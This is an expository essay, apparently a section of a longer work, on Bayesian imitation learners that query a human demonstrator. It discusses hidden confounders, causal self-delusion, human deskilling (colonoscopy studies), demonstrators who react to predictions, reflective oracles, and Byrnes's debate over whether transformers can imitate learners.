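The clerk might instead pick a colour at random each morning and use it for all 40 parcels that day. With one hypothesis for every possible sequence of colours, the prior weight of the true one halves each day. Over 250 working days it falls to 2⁻²⁵⁰, a negative logarithm of 173 nats. If α is smaller than that, the imitator asks about the first parcel of each day, or 250 questions a year. With α at a hundredth of the prior weight, Theorem 1 allows about 5 × 10³⁰⁸ questions. If she continued forever, every sequence would have a prior weight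 of zero, as with any random changes that never stop.

Since her colour changes only overnight, the designer could restart the algorithm every morning with two hypotheses. Theorem 2 would then apply to each day separately. With α = 10⁻⁵, the chance that the true colour drops out of the top set is at most 0.002% a day, or 0.5% a year. The number of questions is still 250, but the imitator needs only two weights and a reasonable α.

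Moods seldom change on such a timetable. Suppose instead that her favourite can switch before each parcel with probability 1%. The designer could apply the minimum rule to her possible current states instead of whole policies, so that the imitator asks whenever the less likely colour has a probability of at least α. After each answer, the chance that her favourite is the other colour is 1% at the next parcel and 5.7% at the sixth. With α = 0.05, the imitator asks at every sixth parcel, and with α = 0.01 or less, at every parcel. None of the five theorems covers this variant, and its questions never become rarer, because her favourite may always have switched since her last answer.

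### Recording the state, or continuing from the log

The clerk could write her colour on a note each morning, which would replace the daily question. The history then contains the state, and "use the colour on the note" is a fair policy that needs no averaging. This works for a colour but is less reliable for tiredness or irritation, which people may misjudge or prefer not to report.

Seo and Unhelkar use records of this kind in their model of teammates who carry boxes. Some of the demonstrations are labelled with the box each person intended to carry. If all of them were, learning the policy would be little more than counting how often each action follows each combination of intention and situation. They label only some demonstrations because sensors can't readily detect a mental state and annotating it by hand takes a lot of work. The imitator also can't learn from labels on old recordings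 which state the person is in today.

It is not always obvious which variables the record must contain. In the driving example of *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), the imitator learns from images without sound, so it misses car horns. The paper's algorithm takes a diagram of which variables influence which and determines whether the imitator can imitate properly from what it observes. If so, the algorithm finds a policy for each action.

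Another repair changes the human's behaviour. The designer tells the clerk to read the log before wrapping each parcel and use the colour she finds there, whoever chose it. Her policy then gives each colour a probability of 1/2 for the first parcel and repeats the logged colour afterwards. This policy is fair. If it is the only hypothesis, the imitator picks the first colour at random, sticks to it, and never asks. Ten parcels are equally likely to be all red or all blue, as they would be from a clerk with an unknown favourite.

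The repair works if the parcels only need to match. But if the clerk prefers red because she knows the customer hates blue, the imitator starts with the wrong colour half the time, and a clerk who follows the log continues the mistake. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a related way to train language models to carry out tasks. A student model performs the first part of a task, and a teacher completes it. Like the clerk, the teacher starts from the log of what came before, but it is free to correct the student's course.

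### Models that take their own actions as evidence

The customer's hatred of blue is a hidden variable that affects both the human's choices and their results. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when a program learns to predict such a human and then acts on its own predictions. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize, so in the recordings, whichever box she opens contains it. A program that has learned this picks a box at random, treats its choice as though the expert had made it, and becomes certain that it will find the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

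Their remedy is to treat the program's own actions as interventions, which are changes made from outside that carry no information about their usual causes. With θ for the location of the prize, a for the action and o for the result, the two ways of updating are

as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second formula omits the factor for the action, just as the averaged policy's formula omits the imitator's choices. It keeps the factor for the result, so the program can still learn from the effects of its actions. Ortega and colleagues add that the right update depends on the direction of cause and effect. If the action came first and determined where the prize was, the program would be right to infer the location from its own choice. The same is true of the clerk who follows the log, because the colour of the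 first parcel, whoever picked it, determines the colours she uses afterwards.

They also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knew the best arm and pulled it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that didn't know the best arm then played three runs of twenty rounds with its own actions treated as evidence, and three with them treated as interventions. When it treated them as evidence, it spent one run almost entirely on arm 3 and another mostly on arm 2, and found the best arm in the remaining run. When it treated them as interventions, it tried several arms in each run and had largely settled on the best one by the end.

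The paper's probabilities explain why disappointing results don't correct the error, although the paper doesn't include this calculation. If the imitator pulls arm 3 and mistakes this for the expert's choice, the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, rise by a factor of 6. If the arm then fails to pay out, the odds fall by a factor of 3. A failed pull therefore doubles the odds overall, which strengthens the wrong belief.

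The Bayesian imitator avoids this mistake in its posterior weights, which change only when the human acts. Each hypothesis still has to use the query record correctly in its own calculations. Payouts affect the weights only through the human's replies. If the class has one averaged policy that treats the imitator's actions as interventions, the imitator learns from the payouts, as in the successful runs, and never asks the human. If the class has five hypotheses, one for each possible best arm, the imitator asks about half the time until it has ruled out four of them, which takes roughly seven answers with α = 0.01. Which class is better depends on whether a wrong pull is worse than a question.

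Ortega and colleagues argue that a learner of this kind needs the expert during training. In their scheme, the learner acts, the expert reveals what she would have done in the same position, and the learner updates its prediction on her answer without treating its own action as evidence. Recordings are not enough, because once the learner picks an action that differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have followed. Another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from a case where the hidden variable was different. More data wouldn't help, so they conclude that learning from recordings alone requires assumptions, such as a set of hypotheses about the hidden variable. They leave open how to combine such assumptions with their training method.

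### Learning an unobserved context

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues study when a learner can work out such a variable, which they call the context, from what happens during an episode (*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, 2022). They compare off-policy methods, which train only on recordings of the expert, with on-policy methods, which also train on what happens when the learner acts. In their version of the five-armed machine, each pull gives a signal of whether the arm was right, and noise sometimes reverses the signal. After 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 trials, the on-policy learner matched the expert at every noise level where the signal carried any information. The off-policy learner did so only in some cases, and in the others it kept repeating its first choice, which was right one time in five.

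A slight change in the signal's noise could switch the off-policy learner from success to failure. If the expert picks the best arm 60% of the time, the learner eventually recovers from a wrong start when the signal is wrong 14% of the time, but can stay stuck forever when it is wrong 15% of the time. These thresholds come from a rough calculation comparing the average evidence from actions and signals, not from a reported result. A less reliable expert makes recovery easier, because her choices are weaker evidence.

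Swamy and colleagues also prove bounds on the learner's average loss per step in very long episodes. For an on-policy learner, the bound is its eventual error times a constant that reflects how hard it is to recover from a mistake. For an off-policy learner, the bound is the sum of all the errors from the beginning, and in some problems early mistakes do cause a loss this large. In simulations of running robots whose target speed only the expert knew, giving the off-policy learner the last five steps of history made it perform worse. The on-policy learner showed no such sharp decline.

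These results require the observations to reveal the context. In the wrapping example they don't, so even an on-policy learner would have to ask. The same problem arises if the context changes at every step and is revealed only once, because earlier steps then provide no information about its current value.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driver who slows down for invisible ice because she has heard the weather forecast. A self-driving car trained on her recordings could conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. According to the paper, this delusion should be large when the expert's actions are predictable and the environment's responses are noisy. The proposed method needs no expert input beyond the recordings. The car first explores, learns to infer the hidden variable from how the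 environment responds, and uses this to interpret the recordings. The method assumes that the variable stays fixed throughout each run, which is more plausible for ice on a road than for a person's mood.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, let hidden variables change during an episode. Some are known to the expert but not the imitator, such as seasonal demand when an airline sets its prices. Others are noise that neither of them sees, such as fluctuating operating costs. If the noise at one step is independent of the noise k steps earlier, the imitator can use the older part of the history to separate the expert's intentions from the noise. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) uses a related technique for a hidden factor that influences several successive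 actions. Shao and colleagues aim to estimate the expert's action given the history, averaged over what she may have known, and the hidden variables themselves remain unidentifiable. A better estimate of this average would make a good hypothesis for the Bayesian imitator, but would give it no more reason to ask questions than the clerk's averaged policy does.

Questions about situations the learner itself reaches can help a lot in practice. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) trained a robot with about 111,500 labels from a teacher. The robot scored 78.8% when all the labels came from the teacher's runs, and 90.7% when most came from situations the robot itself had reached. The paper attributes most of this gain to better coverage of those situations, not to hidden variables. Ortega and colleagues distinguish the benefit of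 better coverage from that of help with hidden variables. A learner that could already predict the expert perfectly in every recorded situation would gain little from better coverage, but it would still need her help with a hidden variable.

Whether large language models treat their own words as evidence depends partly on training. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) trained a model on records of experts who knew the code of a padlock. The model could at best learn the first ten digits, and when it acted by itself, it showed delusions about the last five. Further training on its own outputs reduced these delusions.

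G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that the uncertainty of chat models' next-word predictions was three to four times lower after their own text than after text from elsewhere. A base model, trained only to predict text, showed no such gap between its own text and that of other models. In the chat models, the gap grew with model size and was almost absent at about two billion parameters. Recognizing one's own actions is a first step towards treating them as interventions, but the experiments didn't test whether the models treat them that way. Greater certainty after one's own words could equally be a sign of delusion, as with the imitator that kept pulling arm 3.

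## Humans who respond to being asked or to being predicted

A question can change the person who answers it. The clerk gets tired when she is asked many questions in a day and out of practice when she is asked too few.

### Tired by the questions

Suppose the clerk works for an online shop with 400 requests a day, and

P(wrong reply | h) = 0.01 if she has answered fewer than 100 questions today, and 0.05 otherwise

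This clerk and the others below are invented, and the calculations are illustrative. The rule depends only on the query record and each day's start time. Twenty possible thresholds and ten possible values for each of the two error rates give 2,000 hypotheses, so specifying one takes 7.6 nats. Pre-training works well here. If the imitator asks about all 400 requests in a day, it gains about 2 nats of evidence against the hypothesis that the clerk has a steady 4% error rate, or about 10 nats in a working week.

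The first three theorems hold. Once the imitator has learned the clerk's habits and asks her only about 20 questions a day, she is always rested, and the imitator gives about four wrong replies a day. If she handled all 400 requests herself, she would give about 16 wrong replies, with one wrong reply in the first 100 requests and 15 in the other 300.

Theorems 4 and 5, which compare the imitator with this second clerk, don't apply because she is unfair, and their conclusions also fail. The KL divergence grows by 7.4 nats every day, so the average per request stays near 0.019 nats instead of going to zero. The probability of at most seven wrong replies in a day is about 1% under the human and 95% under the imitator. The imitator makes fewer mistakes because it copies a rested person, while the theorems now compare it with a tired one.

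The imitator may never learn that she tires. A hypothesis with a constant error rate of 1% makes the same predictions as the full rule until she has answered 100 questions in a day, so her replies on quieter days can't rule it out. This does no harm, since Theorem 3 concerns only the histories that actually occur. But if the imitator has learned the full rule and some new disagreement leads to 100 questions in one morning, it will make errors 5% of the time that afternoon, even on requests it handles without asking her.

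### Losing practice

Now suppose the clerk needs practice to keep her skill. Let m be the number of the last 1,000 requests that she handled herself, and let

P(wrong reply | h) = 0.01 if m ≥ 100, and 0.11 − 0.001 × m if m < 100

By Theorem 1, the query probability tends to zero, so m falls towards zero and the clerk's error rate rises to 11%. By Theorem 3, the imitator's error rate rises with hers. If she had handled every request herself, her error rate would still be 1%.

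The decline can start when the imitator finishes learning. Suppose the top set contains the true policy and a rival under which she never loses her skill, with equal prior weights. As she gets out of practice, their predictions diverge, so the imitator asks her more often, which gives her practice. The process settles where the imitator asks at 5% of steps, m is 50 and her error rate is 6%. Customers get a wrong reply only 1.3% of the time because, when the imitator acts alone, it uses the rival's lower error probability.

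With α = 0.001, the imitator needs just under 120 answers to drop the rival from the top set, and it takes about 2,350 requests to collect them. It then stops asking. Over the next 1,000 requests, her error rate rises from 6% to 11%, while the share of wrong replies to customers jumps from 1.3% to 6% and then follows her error rate.

The designer could prevent this with a practice schedule that gives her every tenth request, regardless of whether the imitator can already predict her reply. Over 10,000 requests, the schedule takes 1,000 questions and prevents about 1,000 of the 1,100 wrong replies. Theorem 2 still holds, because it doesn't depend on when the imitator asks, but Theorem 1 doesn't, because the modified imitator never stops asking.

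### Detection rates in colonoscopy

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in doctors. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software entered routine use with those done without AI in the three months after.

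The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a benign growth that can turn into cancer). This rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The review found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after exposure to AI, and it treats the result as an early signal. Nobody assigned examinations to the two periods at random, the periods were short, and all the centres were in one country. A general trend, the season or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. However, *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* notes that the rate fell even though patient and procedural factors would normally have favoured more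 detections.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

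| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is consistent with a modest loss, though probably not with one as large as in Poland. The trial also has weaknesses, since it used polyp size instead of laboratory results, all the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and some of the inexperienced ones did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

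Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the study measured their unassisted performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary and depend on recent assistance, like that of the clerk whose skill depends on her last 1,000 requests. Neither study measured how much skill people lose when a machine takes over whole tasks, because the doctors still carried out every examination themselves. A clerk who rarely handles a refund might therefore lose more.

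### A benchmark that keeps the actual query record

If the human is unfair, the designer could change the benchmark to what she would do at each step given the actual query record, rather than what she would have done if she had acted the whole time. The new benchmark is a process that marks each step as a question with the imitator's own probability θ but takes every action from the human's policy. At unmarked steps, the process uses the reply she would have given then, but she doesn't get tired or gain practice from it.

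A version of Theorem 4 holds for this benchmark without any assumption of fairness. (It isn't in the paper by Cohen and colleagues, but it follows from their first two theorems.) At steps with a question, the two processes choose the action in the same way. At the other steps, while the true policy is in the top set, the imitator's probability for any action is at most 1/(1 − θ) times the ghost's. Such steps occur with probability 1 − θ, so each step adds at most (1 − θ) × ln(1/(1 − θ)) to the divergence, which is never more than θ. With s for the right-hand side of Theorem 1 and E for the event that the true policy stays in the top set,

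KLₜ( imitator given E ‖ ghost ) ≤ t^(2/3) × s^(1/3) / (1 − α/w) − ln(1 − α/w)

The average divergence per step again goes to zero. This holds even in an unfair environment, because the environment receives a query record in both processes and responds to it by the same rule.

But the new benchmark can't show whether asking the human questions, or not asking them, does her any damage. An imitator whose error rate reaches 11% along with the unpractised clerk's still matches the ghost perfectly. If the class describes the clerk by her averaged policy, the ghost also wraps parcels in a random mixture of red and blue, so the imitator's failure in that example would count as a success.

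The biggest loss concerns disasters that the human would never cause. Under the new benchmark, an event is impossible for the imitator only if it is impossible for the human in the condition the query record has left her in. A practised endoscopist might never miss a certain kind of tumour, but one who is out of practice might. It makes sense for a designer who adopts this benchmark to test the human regularly against her own earlier performance, as the Polish study did.

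### A clerk who defies the prediction

Suppose the clerk can see the imitator's predictions and wants to prove it wrong. Let p(a) be the probability that the imitator takes action a without asking. This is the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns to a. The clerk always picks the action with the smallest p(a) and breaks ties by a fixed, deterministic rule.

Her policy can't be in the hypothesis class with a prior weight w above α. If it were, then at any step where it was in the top set, p(a) would be 0 for every action except the one she picks, because her policy gives those actions probability 0. The action she picks has the smallest p(a), so its value would also be 0. The imitator would therefore never act alone at such a step, and θ would be 1.

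By Theorem 2, her policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is greater than zero. In that case θ is 1 at every step, and the sum of the cubed query probabilities is infinite. The expected value of the sum is therefore infinite too, but it is finite by Theorem 1, so the assumption must be false.

The argument shows only that no class can give such a clerk enough weight, not that she can't exist. She can be in the class with a smaller weight, but this doesn't help the imitator. Suppose α is 0.1 and the prior weights are 0.60 for "always approve", 0.35 for "always refuse" and 0.05 for the defiant clerk, who approves in a tie. Her weight is too small for the top set. The other two hypotheses disagree completely, so the imitator asks about the first request, and she approves it. This rules out "always refuse" and raises her weight to 0.077, which is still too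 small. From then on, the imitator approves every request without asking, though the clerk would have refused them all.

Lowering α to 0.01 would bring her policy into the top set, but the policy would then not be well defined at the second request, because of a version of the liar's paradox. If the policy predicts an approval, so does the imitator, and she refuses. If it predicts a refusal, it disagrees completely with "always approve", so both values of p(a) are 0, and she approves when they tie.

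### Milder reactions

A gentler reaction need not lead to a contradiction. Suppose the clerk approves 80% of requests when the imitator gives approval no chance and 30% when it is certain of approval, with a straight line in between:

P(approve | h) = 0.8 − 0.5 × p(approve)

If her policy is the only one in the top set, p(approve) equals her own probability of approving. The equation then has one solution, 0.8/1.5, or about 53%. At this value the prediction is correct even after she reacts to it, so her policy is well defined and the imitator can copy it.

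Any continuous reaction has at least one such point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution when there are more actions, or several reactive hypotheses in the top set. The posterior weights depend only on earlier steps, so the top set at each step has finitely many hypotheses to reconcile.

Whether a consistent prediction exists depends less on how strongly a person reacts to being predicted than on whether the reaction is abrupt. Suppose a clerk approves 51% of requests when the imitator assigns approval a probability below 50%, and 49% otherwise. Her reaction is tiny, but once her policy is alone in the top set, no prediction is consistent, because predicting 51% would lead her to approve 49%, and predicting 49% would lead her to approve 51%. An abrupt reaction in the other direction can allow more than one consistent prediction. If she approves 90% of requests when the imitator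 assigns approval a probability above 50%, and 10% when it assigns a lower one, then 90% and 10% are both consistent.

An imitator can still imitate a clerk who defies a forecast, if the forecast is already in the history. Suppose the manager posts the imitator's forecast each morning, and the clerk does the opposite all day. Doing the opposite of the posted forecast is an ordinary policy with a short description, and once the imitator has learned it, the imitator also does the opposite of the posted forecast. The contradiction arises only when the clerk reacts to the final prediction, which already takes her reaction into account.

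All these clerks are unfair in general, because the imitator's predictions depend on which steps it asked about. Only the first three theorems apply to them.

### Humans who would have to compute the imitator

If nobody posts the predictions, a hypothesis about a clerk who reacts to them has to simulate the imitator. This is hard to do within the class of linear-time programs that Cohen and colleagues suggest. To compute the posterior weights after n steps, a program has to run many other hypotheses on every earlier step at which the imitator asked the clerk. If each run takes time proportional to the length of the history and the imitator has asked at a fixed share of the steps, the total time grows like n², which is more than the class allows.

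If the program is one of the hypotheses in the top set, it would also have to simulate itself. It can't simulate itself completely and then do something more within its own running time. Raising the time limit for the whole class doesn't help, because the imitator must then run slower hypotheses and so needs more time too.

This restriction excludes fewer people than it may seem to. A real clerk does not calculate posterior weights in her head, and is more likely to react to the imitator's last few decisions or to a general impression that it is too lenient. A short program can compute either from the history. The restriction matters most when the demonstrator has a copy of the imitator and runs it before replying.

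### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met the same difficulty earlier. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) studied players in an endlessly repeated game who hold beliefs about one another's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and play the best response. If each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies that the others actually use, play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a little by switching strategies. This positive weight, called a grain of truth, corresponds to realizability for the imitator.

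The condition is hard to meet because the other players are Bayesians too. Their best responses depend on their beliefs about strategies, so a suitable class has to contain the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example of such a class for two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed step or until the other player defects, then always defects. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class.

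Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property because the best response may then be outside the class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. John Nachbar (1997 and 2005) and Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) proved that no class with a grain of truth can have certain combinations of desirable properties.

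The imitator has an easier task than these players, because its class needs to contain the human's policy but not its own. The problem returns when the human's policy depends on the imitator's. The defiant clerk is in effect playing matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ.

### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a way around the paradox in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to settle by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" T may itself consult the oracle, even about T's own output. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Otherwise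 it must answer correctly.

Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a program that queries the oracle for the more likely of the program's two possible outputs and then produces the other one. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong, so it has to answer at random with equal probabilities. The program then produces each output half the time, so neither output is more likely and neither answer is wrong.

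A clerk who consulted such an oracle would also approve half the time once her policy was alone in the top set. The imitator would give each action a probability of 1/2, choose at random for every request and never ask her. This is the equilibrium of matching pennies. The result doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed a fixed rule for ties.

Leike and colleagues (2016) use the oracle to build a class that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs over the class. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extend the construction to more than two actions. They also prove that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over such a class approach an approximate equilibrium in known repeated games, which they say the 2016 paper had not fully established. By their count, the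 first non-trivial class of this kind came 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper.

The class is countable because each policy in it corresponds to a program, so a designer could in principle use it for the imitator. The first drawback is that no program can compute a reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The program in the 2016 paper produces its guesses by searching through partial oracles that answer the first k questions approximately, backtracking whenever it reaches a dead end. Leike and colleagues describe their results as purely theoretical, though they see the approximations as a possible starting point for practical methods.

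All the players must also use the same oracle. When a question has no determined answer, different oracles can answer it differently, so players with different oracles could predict each other incorrectly. Wyeth and colleagues say that equilibria arise naturally only to the extent that a common oracle is natural. Two programs could be designed to use the same approximation of an oracle, but a human player has no oracle.

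The guarantees are only that play eventually gets close to an equilibrium. They don't bound the number of mistakes before then, or the number of questions to a human. In an unknown game, Bayesian players may never get close to an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe players of matching pennies who start out believing that any departure from a fixed sequence of moves will probably end all future reward. One player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads, although the second could win more often by changing. As a remedy, Leike and colleagues propose Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts on it for a while. This provides enough exploration, but an imitator that explored this way could take actions the human would never take, which the minimum rule is meant to prevent.

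The construction would need some changes to work for the imitator, because these results are about players who maximize reward. A hypothesis enters the top set abruptly when its weight reaches the threshold given by α. With the oracle, a program can estimate the weight to any precision, but it may never determine whether the weight is exactly at the threshold. The designer would probably have to randomize there as well.

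Even then, the class would not contain every defiant human. The oracle avoids the paradox by never revealing for certain that two probabilities are exactly equal, but a clerk who reads the imitator's probabilities from a screen can see when both are 50%. If she always refuses in that case, the earlier proof applies to her again, and no class can give her policy a weight above α.

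## Whether a usable class can contain a human who learns

One line of arithmetic describes the learning clerk, because her error rate depends only on how many requests she has handled. Someone who spends ten years becoming an expert is much harder to describe, since what she learns in the fifth year builds on what she learned in the fourth. To include her, the hypothesis class must contain a policy that gives the probabilities of her next action based on everything she has read, tried and been told. A countable class can contain this policy in theory, but researchers disagree about whether any class that a computer can actually use contains it.

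### Computable and linear-time policies

The widest class that Cohen and colleagues describe in detail contains all programs that compute a policy. A human who learns is in this class if a computer could in principle use the history to calculate her action probabilities to any desired precision. The history must also contain everything she learns from, or the program must average over what is missing. Her knowledge on the first day is not in the history, so the program has to include it as data.

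Nobody can run this imitator, because some programs on the list never finish and no general method can distinguish them from slow ones. The imitator could wait forever for an answer from a program that might belong in the top set. Cohen and colleagues point out that limiting the programs to linear time makes the imitator computable. A designer could impose this limit by pairing each program with a number c and stopping the program after c computing steps per entry in the history.

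The list is still infinite, but long programs have too little prior weight to reach the top set, so the imitator only has to check the shorter ones. This helps little. Suppose, for illustration, that the clerk's true policy is a program of 200 bits, α is a hundredth of its prior weight, and she has answered 1,000 refund requests with an approval rate of 85%. Her true policy gives this record a probability of about 2⁻⁶¹⁰, while a longer program might predict every reply with certainty. To rule that out by direct search, the imitator would have to check programs of up to about 1,017 bits, and there could be around 10³⁰⁶ of them. Cohen and colleagues call the linear-time class "marginally more practical".

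The time limit itself excludes few learners. A program can start with the human's first-day knowledge and revise it after each entry in the history. If each revision takes at most a fixed amount of work, the total work grows linearly with the length of the history. A human brain does a limited amount of work per second, so a person who learns should fit if each step covers a limited stretch of time, though the constant c may be enormous. Replaying the history from the beginning at each of 10,000 steps would take about 50 million revisions, while a program that saved its state between steps would need only 10,000.

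### Byrnes's argument

A practical imitator would use a much smaller class, probably the functions that some type of neural network can compute. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher at Astera, argued that such a class leaves out anyone who truly learns.

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games. It starts with random moves and keeps adjusting the parameters of a neural network so that its later moves score better. Suppose a designer trains a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the program's next move as the program improves at one game over a million iterations. The designer then freezes the transformer's parameters and lets it play by itself. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point where it played far better than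 anything in its training data.

The example involves two learning algorithms. One adjusted the transformer's parameters during training and has since stopped. The other adjusts the Q-network's parameters as that network plays, and the frozen transformer has to reproduce its effects using only activations, the temporary values a network computes while processing an input. Byrnes doubts that activations can stand in for millions of parameter updates that build on one another. He thinks the only practical way to find the result of those updates is to carry them out.

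He grants that a Bayesian mixture over all computable programs, given unlimited compute, would converge to the Q-network, because one of its hypotheses is the Q-network together with its update rule. But training a transformer converges at best to the transformer that comes closest to the Q-network. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, he accepts realizability for the class of all programs but denies it for the class of transformers.

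Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. He thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory. But he doesn't think it can imitate the month of study in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years developing a field missing from the training data.

The Bayesian imitator updates only by moving weight between fixed hypotheses, and each hypothesis has to reproduce the human's learning from the history by itself. If the hypotheses are all frozen transformers, the objection applies to every one of them.

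### A model that has never seen linear algebra

A thought experiment in the discussion of Byrnes's post illustrates the claim. Someone trains a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then gives it several textbooks on the subject as input. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further. He said nobody had tried this, and his supporting impressions of existing models date from early 2026.

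His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A student can't understand eigenvectors before she understands matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication before she knows what a matrix is. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which uses the results of the layers before it, so it has to work out the whole chain of new concepts within those layers every time it produces a word. A human student learns the concepts over weeks or months, and her brain changes as she does, so she can easily read a sentence that once meant nothing to her.

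One commenter replied that the model can write notes. Each word a model produces carries the result of its last layer back into its first, so a long text can carry a long series of reasoning steps. The model could work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation that suits it, and start from that explanation later. Further training might teach it to notice when an explanation has failed and try another. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that ordinary training on text may not teach it.

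Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook material. The model reads them with the same unchanged parameters, so they help only if some text could explain eigenvectors to it within a single pass through its layers. He added that a student who could send her finished notes back to her earlier self would not save herself much work. The commenter still found it plausible that suitable notes exist for near-future models, and the two did not agree.

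For an imitator, where the notes are kept also matters. If the human writes down what she has learned and the history includes her notes, a policy can use them directly. If the model writes its own notes, they are part of the hypothesis's internal computation, and they have to lead to the mistakes she would have made and the insights she would have had at that point. Good notes could easily make the model learn better than she did.

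### Which learners need many steps in a row

Another commenter thought that Byrnes had blamed the wrong thing. A transformer with D layers can carry out at most on the order of D successive steps of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters, however long its input is. This limit comes from the network's fixed depth and would be the same if the model had been trained by reward instead of imitation. Recurrent networks, which update a state at every step and carry it forward, don't have this limit.

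The limit affects some learners much more than others. The clerk's count of requests and the running averages of Giles and Chan's simulated learners don't depend on the order of events, so a network can compute them from the whole history at once. A shallow network can therefore represent these people, even after thousands of lessons. The Q-network is different, because each update uses estimates that earlier updates produced. So is the student of linear algebra. (The comparison with these learners is not part of the discussion.)

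Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle imitate a learner with a billion parameters, using each of its steps to imitate one of the learner's updates. He strongly doubts that training would ever produce such a network, or that the network could avoid being many orders of magnitude slower than the learner.

### The exchange with Wyeth

This dispute began in 2025 with an AI alignment proposal by Cole Wyeth. In the proposal, a human takes advice from a slightly smarter AI under strict rules, an imitator learns to copy the two of them together, and the process repeats with the copy in the human's place. Byrnes objected that imitation can capture a person as she is at one moment, but not how she works things out over weeks and months. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too.

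Byrnes answered that the same could be said of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. It chooses each move through a search that queries a network of 30 million parameters thousands of times, and it adjusts those parameters after each game. He agreed that an astronomically large recurrent network might be able to emulate all this, but thought the approach hopeless in practice.

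He then proposed a specific claim to settle the matter. Suppose AlphaZero's training were stopped at a chess rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and a transformer were trained on the record of its progress and then frozen. The claim was that the transformer could continue the improvement by itself to 3500, far above any human. Byrnes thought this was false, and Wyeth at first agreed, calling it "certainly false". When Byrnes explained that he was asking about future imitation learners too, Wyeth said that it would work for them. He said they would need the same chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero, but not the same search or training procedure.

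The pseudonymous writer gwern argued that a language model could do the search in text. The model would write out about 200 Go positions with an estimated value for each point on the board, look ahead, and correct the estimates. But in his design the model also trains on the corrected estimates, which changes its parameters. Byrnes did not object, because he was arguing that something has to update the parameters as the system runs.

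Wyeth and Byrnes returned to the subject after the 2026 post. Wyeth wrote that the real objection seemed to be that current imitation algorithms are not good enough. In his view, an imitator trained only to match the human can learn to run a learning algorithm, with real or simulated parameter updates. Byrnes agreed in principle with one version of this. If a designer writes down a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings, and the family includes the teacher, imitation can find the settings that match. He left aside whether anyone could write down a family that includes a human.

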